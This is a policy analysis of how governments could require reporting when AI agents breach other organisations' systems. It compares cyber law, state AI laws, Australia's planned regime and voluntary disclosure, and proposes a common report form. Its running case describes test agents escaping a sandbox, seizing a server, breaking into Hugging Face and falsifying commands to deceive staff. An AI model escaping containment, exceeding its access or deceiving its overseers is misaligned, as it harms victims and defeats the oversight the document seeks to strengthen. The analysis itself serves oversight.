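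Even with a wider trigger, the state laws would leave out many people who run agents, because they apply only to companies that train the largest models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call for independent reporting on open models and agents as well. They cite a June demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models, running locally, could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A cyber law could cover a company that accidentally ran such an agent, whatever the model's size.

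A wider trigger alone would also not help the flower shop, because the report goes to a state office. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to pass information to vulnerable companies, but this adds a step when the developer could call the victim directly.

### Creating a national regime for AI incidents

Australia has the most developed plan for a national regime. After an OpenAI agent breached its Medicare statistics portal, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a review. The resulting *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* finds that both the timing and the method of OpenAI's first disclosure were inadequate. The government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations.

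The third recommendation is that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. The fourth is to explore ways of supporting timely reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for developers and others who disclose them (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). The first two are to build closer ties with the companies, for instance by exchanging staff and encouraging them to do safety research in Australia. The review also covers criminal law, how agencies handle incidents, and the government's own cyber defences.

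The government has since gone beyond its earlier wording, "consider" and "explore", which committed it to little. According to Bot Mutiny, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese plans legislation in 2027 and a regulator that can impose significant penalties. Rapid notice to the government is one of six duties under discussion. The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the new standards would apply to all frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. Australia could therefore apply its standards to a test that a company runs in California, if the company wants Australian customers.

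The review also contains the best argument for a separate regime. It finds that Australia's incident procedures work well for malicious cyber activity but were not designed to identify and respond to a novel event of this kind. Officials were unsure how novel the breach was, so they didn't consider its wider implications early. A regulator that specialises in AI might have seen them sooner. However, the government could also train its cyber agencies to recognise such events, and the review recommends better information sharing between existing bodies.

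A national regime can also try to do too much by seeking both to learn from incidents and to punish developers for them. The eighth recommendation asks officials to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that doesn't take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm. A developer's candid report on why a sandbox failed could then become the main evidence against it, and people won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine, and found that systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability because the two goals often call for opposite designs.

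Compulsory reporting reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the company still decides how thoroughly to investigate and how much to write. Australia's fourth and eighth recommendations work against each other, but they could be compatible if a protected first report went to one body and any prosecution relied on evidence that another body had gathered independently.

In the United States, the main proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Obernolte says it requires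 timely reports of "serious safety incidents", but that phrase would probably not cover the flower shop case. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought in August to add language on model containment to the bill.

An earlier House bill, introduced on 25 June, would instead require developers to report a model's dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Those reports would tell the government what a model can do, which tests may show long before the model does it to anyone. But a breach through a weak password might reveal no new capability to report.

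Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, argue that Congress, not only the states, must act because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. But a federal law could also stop states from requiring wider reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a commentary on the Frontier Act, explains that the bill would override state law on three functions and leave states free to regulate deployment. If incident reporting is one of those functions and the federal trigger for reporting is narrow, California could lose the chance to widen its own trigger.

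None of this looks imminent. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that hasn't become law by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) reports that House Democrats plan to investigate AI companies and push for new rules, while Republicans complain that the government isn't enforcing existing laws. Better enforcement could help with the power company but not with the flower shop, because no existing law clearly requires anyone to tell the shop.

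The UK may face the same choice. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the country's approach to AI. Ministers could fill that gap through the cyber bill or through a separate AI law.

### Leaving it to the companies

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Fischer and Presta write that the companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia) committed to four layers of controls and audits. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, with room for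 federal legislation later. Basu (2026) puts the terms more bluntly as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The White House became more demanding in October. Hoefer recounts that after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, a new White House task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to work out how companies should report breaches to the federal government. The next day, three federal agencies, including CISA, published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

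A task force can't create a legal duty by announcing one. But a developer that wants the government's goodwill before its next release has good reason to comply, so calling compliance "voluntary" may understate the pressure on the developer.

This option is stronger than its critics tend to admit. Most of what the public knows about the Hugging Face breach comes from documents that no US law required, including OpenAI's technical report and METR's outside investigation. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, almost certainly more than a narrow reporting law would have required. Companies can also change their practices within weeks, while CISA has spent more than four years on the CIRCIA rule.

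But a company that discloses voluntarily also chooses when to disclose and what to leave out. OpenAI knew of the Medicare breach for about a month before it told the agency, and METR agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Arnold and Llerena add that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. A voluntary system therefore puts the most honest company at a disadvantage, and a compulsory minimum level of disclosure would protect that company.

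An outside auditor can tell a company's board that its sandboxes don't fully contain its models, and a good audit may prevent the next breach. But an audit doesn't help a victim like the flower shop unless someone has also agreed to warn victims.

Industry agreements have a similar limit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an agreement under which companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of how the companies use the agreement unclear. Such an agreement could help one developer avoid a problem another has had, such as Irregular's misconfiguration, which affected four of its clients, but a power company isn't a party to it.

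A government could improve on this by running the voluntary system itself. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto, Thallam and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary national hub for reports of AI failures, accidents and security breaches. Such a hub would give companies somewhere to send reports, but they could choose not to use it.

### What each option would catch

The table assumes a trigger like Arnold and Llerena's for the AI laws and uses the wording of Australia's third recommendation for the national regime.

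| | Cyber law: whoever causes it reports | AI laws with a wider trigger | National AI regime | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower shop | Yes, if any entry counts | Yes, as a security failure | Yes, as an agent's cyber incident | Perhaps, when the company chooses |
| Power company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably, when the company chooses |
| Caught escape | Not under the new duty | Yes | Yes, as misaligned behaviour | Seldom |
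| Who learns | Victim and cyber agency | State office or the EU's AI Office | National AI regulator | Whomever the company tells |
| Minor reports | Hundreds a year, or few with two thresholds | Hundreds, or thousands if any deception counts | Hundreds, or thousands if any misalignment counts | Few |

OpenAI has notified about 100 organisations. If it had also sent an authority one report for each, and the other five signatories of the accord had sent as many, the authority would have received about 600 reports, or fewer than two a day over a year. This rough estimate could be too high, because OpenAI found many of these incidents in a backlog of old test runs, or too low, because companies will run more agents next year.

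The number of escape reports also looks manageable. California's Attorney General says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Six companies with 80 cases each would file 480 reports, or about nine a week if all the cases occurred within a year. Some of these reports would concern breaches already included in the first count.

Deception is much more common. More than 7% of the thousand-odd transcripts that METR received contained falsified commands. If each of those transcripts required a report, one set of tests would have produced at least 70 reports, and large developers run tests constantly. A law that covers "misaligned behaviour" therefore needs a further condition, such as the agent having gained access nobody had given it. It should also let a developer file one report for a whole test run.

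### Protecting victims or learning about models

The advocates differ most over whom the report is for, but they agree on more than their choice of law suggests. None of them thinks the power company should be left uninformed, and few would want a regulator to study every cheating agent.

| | To protect victims | To learn about models |
|---|---|---|
| Most useful facts | Times, accounts and systems entered | Instructions, safeguards and the model's behaviour |
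| Useful within | Hours or days | Weeks or months |
| Best recipient | Victim and cyber agency | Specialists in AI safety |
| Who should report | Anyone whose agent broke in | Developers of the most capable models |
| Value of a report on the caught escape | Low | High |

The difference is clearest in the timing of reports. Arnold and Llerena think that many events, including those like the Hugging Face breach, may allow a relaxed timetable so that the company can concentrate on containing the damage. If rapid reporting got in the way, they would have the company send a simple notice first and a fuller account later. A relaxed timetable is sensible for a government trying to understand models, because a careful report in October is more informative than a confused one in July. But it could be disastrous for a victim that hasn't noticed the intruder. Services Australia, for example, needed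 a two-sentence notice in August much more than an analysis in November.

A legislature can serve both purposes, but it shouldn't expect to do so with one deadline and one recipient. The duty to warn the victim and the cyber agency fits best in cyber law, which can require a short, fast report regardless of how advanced the model was. The duty to explain the model's behaviour fits in a state or national AI law and can allow more time. If only one duty can pass, it should be the duty to warn, because victims can't protect themselves from a breach they don't know about. Companies have already shown some willingness to publish lessons about their models.

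Wei and Heim note that different parties often know different things about the same event, which is a reason to accept reports from people other than the developer. One study they cite estimated that 91% of aircraft collisions with wildlife were reported to the US aviation regulator. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the regulator's database and added details to another 7%. In the Hugging Face case, neither company could have explained the breach as quickly alone. A testing contractor, a victim or an engineer at the developer may know something the developer's own report leaves out, so an AI regime that accepts reports only from developers would collect less information.

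### Whether near misses should count

Cyber law and AI safety define "near miss" differently. Wei and Heim distinguish near misses, which could have caused harm but didn't, from harm events, and both from the flaws that make them possible, such as a badly configured firewall. The visit to the flower shop might be a near miss under their definition, since nobody lost anything, but a security team would consider it a completed intrusion. The caught escape is a near miss under either definition, so it is the better test of whether a law should cover near misses.

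The argument for counting incidents that harm only the developer is that they can warn of worse ones. NASA's confidential reporting system for US aviation receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, because airlines would rather learn from a close call than from a crash. OpenAI had its own close call when it found on 5 July that agents had taken over one of its servers. A law that covered only harm to others would not have required a report then, when there was the best opportunity to prevent what followed.

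Opponents of a duty to report can fairly say that catching an escape shows the safeguards are working. The duty would fall hardest on the developers that monitor their agents best, since a company that doesn't look has nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies may likewise skip or weaken risk assessments if a finding creates a duty. They propose setting minimum standards for the assessments and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that nobody suffers for having found a problem.

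Periodic reports would be enough for most near misses. If six developers each sent a summary every three months, a regulator would read 24 documents a year instead of hundreds of notices, and could still see which kinds of sandbox keep failing. It would learn of each escape too late to intervene, but that matters little if staff have fully contained the escape.

Prompt reporting matters a great deal if the developer is about to run the same test again. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after finding the takeover, and its agents were soon back on the internet. Arnold and Llerena list the plans for restarting, and the safeguards that will be in place, among the things officials should ask about after a breach. A near-miss rule could require a developer whose agent had seized a server to send a short notice covering both before resuming the test. If the developer wasn't resuming the test, it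 could leave the event for its next summary. The rule would produce few reports, and they would arrive while someone could still object to the restart.

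## Designing one report that serves several laws

A developer whose agent breaks into several organisations may have to describe the same test run to authorities in several countries, each with its own form. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) cites an official count of 13 incident reporting forms and 10 websites in the US federal government. Only three of the 22 federal agencies that require reports accept another agency's form.

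Healey argues that governments won't be able to merge these forms until they know which decisions the information is for, because those decisions determine the deadlines and the questions. Cyber agencies and AI regulators need different facts at different speeds, so a single report would have to give each authority its own parts at different times.

### Clauses that already limit duplicate reports

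CIRCIA, the statute that CISA administers, exempts a covered entity from reporting to CISA if a law, regulation or contract already requires it to give another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time. The two agencies must also have an agreement and a working way to share reports. CISA proposed in 2024 to post these agreements publicly so companies could check which ones they may rely on. A developer that finds an agent in control of a server holding protected defence information might eventually use the exception, because it already has to report the incident to the Defense Department within 72 hours.

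The exception doesn't help a developer whose agent has entered someone else's systems, because CIRCIA doesn't require the developer to report in that case. The victim may have to report, but it can't rely on a report that the developer sent to another agency. Reports to California or the EU don't count either, because the exception covers only federal agencies.

California's SB 53 has a clause that could let a federal report replace the state one. Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document, and a developer that declares it will follow that document can satisfy California's reporting section by complying with it. According to the text on CounselStack, the federal standards must be at least substantially equivalent to California's, and the document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The document doesn't have to require any report to California.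 A developer that opts in and then breaks the federal standards violates SB 53.

No federal law yet requires reports of critical safety incidents, so Cal OES has nothing obvious to designate. CIRCIA would be a poor candidate because it covers cyber incidents in general. Federal guidance is more promising because the White House task force is already working out how companies should report breaches to the federal government. If the task force published suitable guidance and Cal OES designated it, that voluntary guidance would bind every developer that opted in. But equivalent federal standards could be as narrow as California's, and then neither government would receive a report on a breach like Hugging Face's.

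The EU's AI Act limits duplicate reports only for high-risk systems. Article 73(9) requires a provider with equivalent reporting duties under another EU law to report only infringements of fundamental rights, and Article 73(10) has a similar rule for medical devices. Article 55, which covers general-purpose models, has no such clause. A developer that also sells cloud services may therefore have to report one breach to a national cyber team under NIS2 and again to the AI Office.

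Ampyx Cyber notes that US electric utilities can use a Department of Energy form to submit the incident reports required by their industry's security standard. Sharing a form saves some writing, but the two reporting regimes still have different thresholds, so a utility must work out separately whether each one applies. A common form for AI breaches could probably provide about the same benefit without new legislation.

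### The EU's single reporting point

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an EU-level portal where companies would report incidents under NIS2, the GDPR, DORA and some other laws. The proposal did not cover incident reports required by the AI Act.

The portal is still a proposal, and the member states don't want it in that form. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their negotiating position on 21 October. White reports that they would prefer an entry point in each country, to respect differences between national laws. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that the Council wants an EU-level information point and more harmonised cross-border notification rules. Talks can't begin until Parliament has its own position. According to *Digital Omnibus*, an article from the Swedish employers'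 federation Svenskt Näringsliv, divisions within the EPP, the largest group, led to a pause in Parliament's negotiations.

Either version would help a hospital that has to report the same breach under NIS2 and the GDPR, but wouldn't help a developer much unless the legislators added the AI Act. They could do this with fairly little effort by having each entry point forward the AI part of a report to the AI Office.

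### What the report should contain

Existing cyber forms would supply most of the common core. King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* lists the contents of a CIRCIA report, including the function of the affected networks, the tactics used, the suspected culprit and the steps taken in response. Mascellino reports that CISA's new voluntary form describes an intruder's activity in terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. ATT&CK suits AI agents well because it puts stealing a password in the same category whether a person or an AI does it.

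The form's question about insider threats is harder to answer, because an agent that takes over its developer's server is arguably an insider there but an outsider at the hospital it enters an hour later. A common form should therefore describe each organisation's incident separately, under a shared reference number.

In the tables below, "summary" means a sentence or two. This is the common core:

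| Field | Victim | Cyber agency | Data protection authority | AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, testing contractor and victim, with contacts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| When access began and ended, and when each party noticed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Systems and accounts entered, and how | Yes | Yes | Summary | Summary |
| Network addresses used, and anything left behind | Yes | Yes | No | No |
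| Data read, copied or changed, how many people it concerns, and where any copies are now | Yes | Summary | Yes | Summary |
| Whether the agent has stopped, and what others should do | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The AI part goes mainly to AI authorities:

| Field | Victim | Cyber agency | Data protection authority | AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every model involved, and whether it is public, awaiting release or only for research | Summary | Yes | No | Yes |
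| Task, instructions and incentives | No | Summary | No | Yes |
| Safeguards that staff had switched off, and who approved this | No | Summary | No | Yes |
| What the monitoring caught, and how long that took | Summary | Summary | No | Yes |
| Signs that a model deceived staff or altered its records | If it affects the victim's evidence | Summary | No | Yes |
| Whether other instances may still be active | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
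| Similar earlier incidents, and plans for restarting the test | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Some of these fields decide whether a law applies. The AI Act's duty can depend on whether a released model took part, and California's on whether a model deceived its developer. Other fields, such as the one about other instances, matter for safety. In July OpenAI found a related model still running days after it had stopped the research model, so that field must accept "unknown" as an answer. That answer would at least give the victim a reason to keep watching.

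The fuller report should answer Arnold and Llerena's questions about the sandbox and about how the tested system's safeguards differed from those of public models. Without those answers, an authority can't tell whether a breach shows a new ability or a badly configured server.

SB 53 requires the developer to explain why an event qualifies, so the common form should have one box to mark the event as "suspected" and another to file without conceding that the law applies. Otherwise lawyers may delay a useful notice while they argue about whether the event meets a definition.

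A breach with several victims needs a separate annex for each, so that a hospital doesn't learn about a bank's weaknesses. The victim and the contractor could file shorter versions under the same reference number. Wei and Heim describe a similar arrangement at MedWatch, the US system for reporting problems with medicines, which has different formats for different reporters within one main system.

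### Two documents and the existing deadlines

The developer would send an early notice within 24 hours of reasonably believing that its model had entered another organisation's systems. A full report would follow within 30 days of the notice. The next table assumes that each law applies to the company filing and that all the reporting periods start at the same time, though they often won't.

| Law | Early notice (24 hours) | Full report (30 days) | What else the company must do |
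|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Serves as the early warning | Serves as the final report, if the incident is over | Send severity and technical traces within 72 hours |
| GDPR | Serves as the first notification, if it covers the personal data | Completes the notification | Supply missing facts without undue delay |
| CIRCIA, as proposed | Serves as the 72-hour report, if it contains the required facts already available | Adds detail | Report substantial new facts promptly |
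| California, New York and Illinois | Meets the reporting deadlines, if it gives the reasons the event qualifies | Not required | Tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| EU Code of Practice | Serves as the initial report | Serves as the final report, if the root cause is known | Send updates at least every four weeks until then |
| SEC Item 1.05 | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | File publicly within four business days of finding the incident material |

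Two documents are therefore not quite enough, because NIS2's 72-hour notification needs its own update and other laws require the company to report important new facts before day 30. The company could make these updates in the same online form, and each authority would see the new version of any field it is entitled to see.

CISA couldn't adopt the 24-hour deadline, because CIRCIA forbids it to require an incident report earlier than 72 hours after a covered entity reasonably believes the incident has occurred. Congress could set a shorter deadline by creating a separate duty for developers.

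Thirty days may be too short for a complete investigation, but a company can mark what it doesn't yet know.

### Confidentiality, enforcement and privilege

A full report makes it easy for regulators, victims and prosecutors to see what the company did wrong. The usual remedy is to keep the report confidential and restrict its use. Ampyx Cyber says some utilities disclose only what the law requires, partly because they worry about where sensitive details will end up.

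CIRCIA gives incident reports strong protections, set out in the U.S. Code section *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*. Reports are exempt from federal and state public records laws, and submitting one doesn't waive legal privilege. Nobody can use a report, or drafts written solely to prepare it, as evidence in court. Regulators can't base an enforcement action against a covered entity on information about a covered incident that they obtained only through a report to CISA. These protections also cover voluntary reports.

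The protections for reports to CISA don't fully fit developer-caused breaches. The limit on enforcement applies to information about a "covered cyber incident", so a developer that volunteers a report about a breach at a flower shop can't be sure the limit applies. CISA must also remove the name of "the victim who reported the information" before sharing it publicly. A developer reporting a break-in at another organisation isn't the victim, so CISA could arguably publish the developer's name.

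The larger problem for a joint report is that the limit on using reports for enforcement doesn't apply to a regulator that expressly lets companies meet its own reporting duty by filing with CISA. If California accepted a CISA filing in place of its own report, it could use that filing against the developer. Each regulator that joins could therefore make the company's lawyers more nervous about what goes into the report. A law creating the joint report would need to limit how every authority that receives it can use it.

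Until CIRCIA's rule takes effect, a developer can seek protection for a voluntary report under the older Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme. The U.S. Code requires a written report to carry an express statement, such as a marking that the company is submitting it voluntarily. A security team emailing CISA in a hurry could easily forget the statement, so the common form should add it automatically.

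Companies often have a law firm hire the investigators, hoping that legal privilege will keep their findings out of court. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, describe the law on this as uncertain. Protection can depend on whether outside lawyers hired and supervised the security firm, what the firm did and who paid. So a cautious lawyer may prefer that nobody write down a root cause.

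Most of the early notice doesn't raise this problem, because US privilege protects communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts. The time an agent entered a server, for example, isn't privileged even if a lawyer was the first to learn it. The full report is riskier because it includes analysis. SB 53's reporting section has no equivalent of CIRCIA's rule on waiver, and most US courts hold that a company that voluntarily gives a privileged document to a regulator can no longer withhold it from others. The joint report therefore needs a non-waiver rule that covers every recipient.

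### The information-sharing law that may lapse

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects US companies from lawsuits over sharing technical signs of an attack with one another or the government. Its antitrust exemption would matter if rival developers wanted to warn one another about a contractor's faulty test. The law is due to lapse on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that three dozen business groups have asked for a ten-year renewal.

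A lapse in the 2015 law would mostly affect messages between companies, including a developer's warning to a victim. CIRCIA's protections for reports to CISA come from a separate statute and would remain. A lapse would be a poor reason for a developer to withhold a warning, because the 2015 law protects the act of sharing and has never protected a company from liability for the break-in itself. Some lawyers would still ask for a day or two to consider the risk, so Congress should renew the law or include an equivalent protection for warnings to victims in any new reporting duty.

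### What secrecy costs

If OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach only confidentially, researchers could not have checked its account and other companies could not have learned from it. Customers also have an interest in knowing whether a developer keeps its models under control.

Official summaries won't fill this gap. Once CIRCIA's rule is in force, CISA must brief congressional leaders every month on the number of reports and any trends. California's annual summary will be anonymised, but there are so few frontier developers that it can include little detail without revealing who they are.

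A better rule would require a short public account of each serious breach within about 90 days. The account would name the developer and omit details that could help another attacker. The victim should be able to stay anonymous. A developer could ask for more time if a weakness was still unfixed, but not to avoid embarrassment.

Confidentiality can also protect a negligent developer. Suppose a developer ignored three alerts before its agent entered a hospital's network, and admits this in its report. Under CIRCIA's approach, the hospital can't use the report in court, but it can still demand the alerts and the staff emails about them. It loses the admission and the hint about where to look. That seems acceptable in exchange for a frank report, provided the hospital gets its own annex and can use that in court.

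Regulators should be able to use the report to order fixes, but should have to base any fine on the company's logs and other evidence. Wei and Heim propose separate systems for learning and for accountability. A single form could achieve something similar if the use of each part were restricted, although companies will trust the restrictions only after regulators have respected them for a while. A company that knowingly lies or leaves something out should lose the protection.

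### Criminal liability

These protections are weakest against prosecutors. CIRCIA lets federal agencies use a report to investigate and prosecute offences arising from the incident, even though the report can't be evidence at trial. A prosecutor could use the report to decide which logs to demand, then build a case from those logs.

Nobody knows how strong such a case would be. HSF Kramer explains that section 3 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act covers "causing an act to be done", and that recklessness about the damage can be enough. The firm doubts that this applies to an operator who didn't know its agent would act against someone else's system. But that defence gets weaker with each escape, because a developer that has listed earlier incidents in its reports will find it hard to say that the next one was unforeseeable.

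The most useful fields are therefore also the riskiest to fill in honestly. HSF Kramer expects future disputes to centre on the record of which safeguards were in place and why. An engineer who approved switching them off may want a personal lawyer before explaining the decision, and in the United States can refuse to give self-incriminating testimony. The early notice should ask only whether the company approved the change. The full report can give the approver's job title, with the name given only to investigators who need it.

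In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main hacking statute. It could publish a similar policy against charging developers for accidental breaches that they stop, report promptly and help to repair. The policy shouldn't protect a company that keeps running a test it knows to be unsafe, and it wouldn't bind state or foreign prosecutors.

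### Passing reports between authorities

According to the text of CIRCIA on FindLaw, any federal agency that receives a cyber incident report must send it to CISA within 24 hours, once the final rule takes effect. CISA then has 24 hours to make the information available to other appropriate agencies, which the President can designate. These could include a federal body that evaluates AI models, so Congress would not need to create a new channel for the AI part of a report.

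State reporting is harder to connect with other governments' systems. California may send reports to the federal government but doesn't have to, and its law lists no foreign authority among the recipients. Arnold and Llerena criticise limits in some state laws on sharing companies' assessments of the models they use internally. A state agency might hold the only warning of a national security problem but lack the staff to understand it. Arnold and Llerena would rather such reports went to the federal government, which has more expertise.

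In the simplest arrangement, the first authority to receive the report would forward each part automatically. Cyber teams already label documents with the Traffic Light Protocol, a colour code for how widely a recipient may share them. Each field in the form could carry such a label, so that network addresses reach hospitals within hours while details of a model's safeguards stay with a few specialists.

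Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators whose countries have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. Arnold and Llerena see this as a way for US authorities to learn from reports to the AI Office. The article doesn't require sharing, however. Officials also can't negotiate an arrangement in the first 24 hours of an incident, so governments would have to sign one beforehand.

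Confidentiality alone may not reassure a developer. A US agency could keep a European report secret and still use it to open an investigation. A developer might also fear that a report protected in Washington would become the basis for an EU fine. Any agreement to share reports should therefore hold the recipient to the original limits on their use. Urgent warnings to victims should not depend on such an agreement, since a cyber agency can pass on an address and a time without revealing anything about the model.

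### The Hugging Face case under this design

Suppose that a law had required OpenAI to use this report in July 2026, including for a seized server before it restarted a test.

| Date | What happened | Under the design |
|---|---|---|
| 5–7 July | OpenAI found the takeover of its server, told JFrog about the software flaw and resumed tests | OpenAI also notifies the cyber and AI authorities before resuming |
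| 16 July | Hugging Face, which had told law enforcement, published a notice | Hugging Face also files the victim's version, with the attacker marked unknown |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face, the EU authorities and the public | The same notice also goes to CISA and California |
| 28 July | OpenAI corrected its description of the research model | The correction reaches every authority that received the original |
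| 20 August | OpenAI had not yet published its technical report, which came on 26 August | The full report is due, with open questions marked |

The report would have made the biggest difference before the restart. To fill in the field on earlier incidents, whoever was handling the takeover would have had to ask other teams, and might have heard about the message board and the internet access in May. An authority would also have seen the restart plans. But a tired responder could have written "none known" in the field on earlier incidents, and an official without the power to stop the test could only have asked questions.

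California would have had a notice in July, even if OpenAI had ticked the box to concede nothing. If OpenAI's staff knew about the falsified commands before the state hearing on 10 August, the company could have sent Cal OES an update before the agency's deputy director testified. The breach would still have had to meet the same legal definition, and officials might have reached the same conclusion.

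Hugging Face would still have had to investigate the intrusion, change its credentials and make any reports it owed. It would have heard from OpenAI sooner only if someone had matched the two companies' reports before 20 July.
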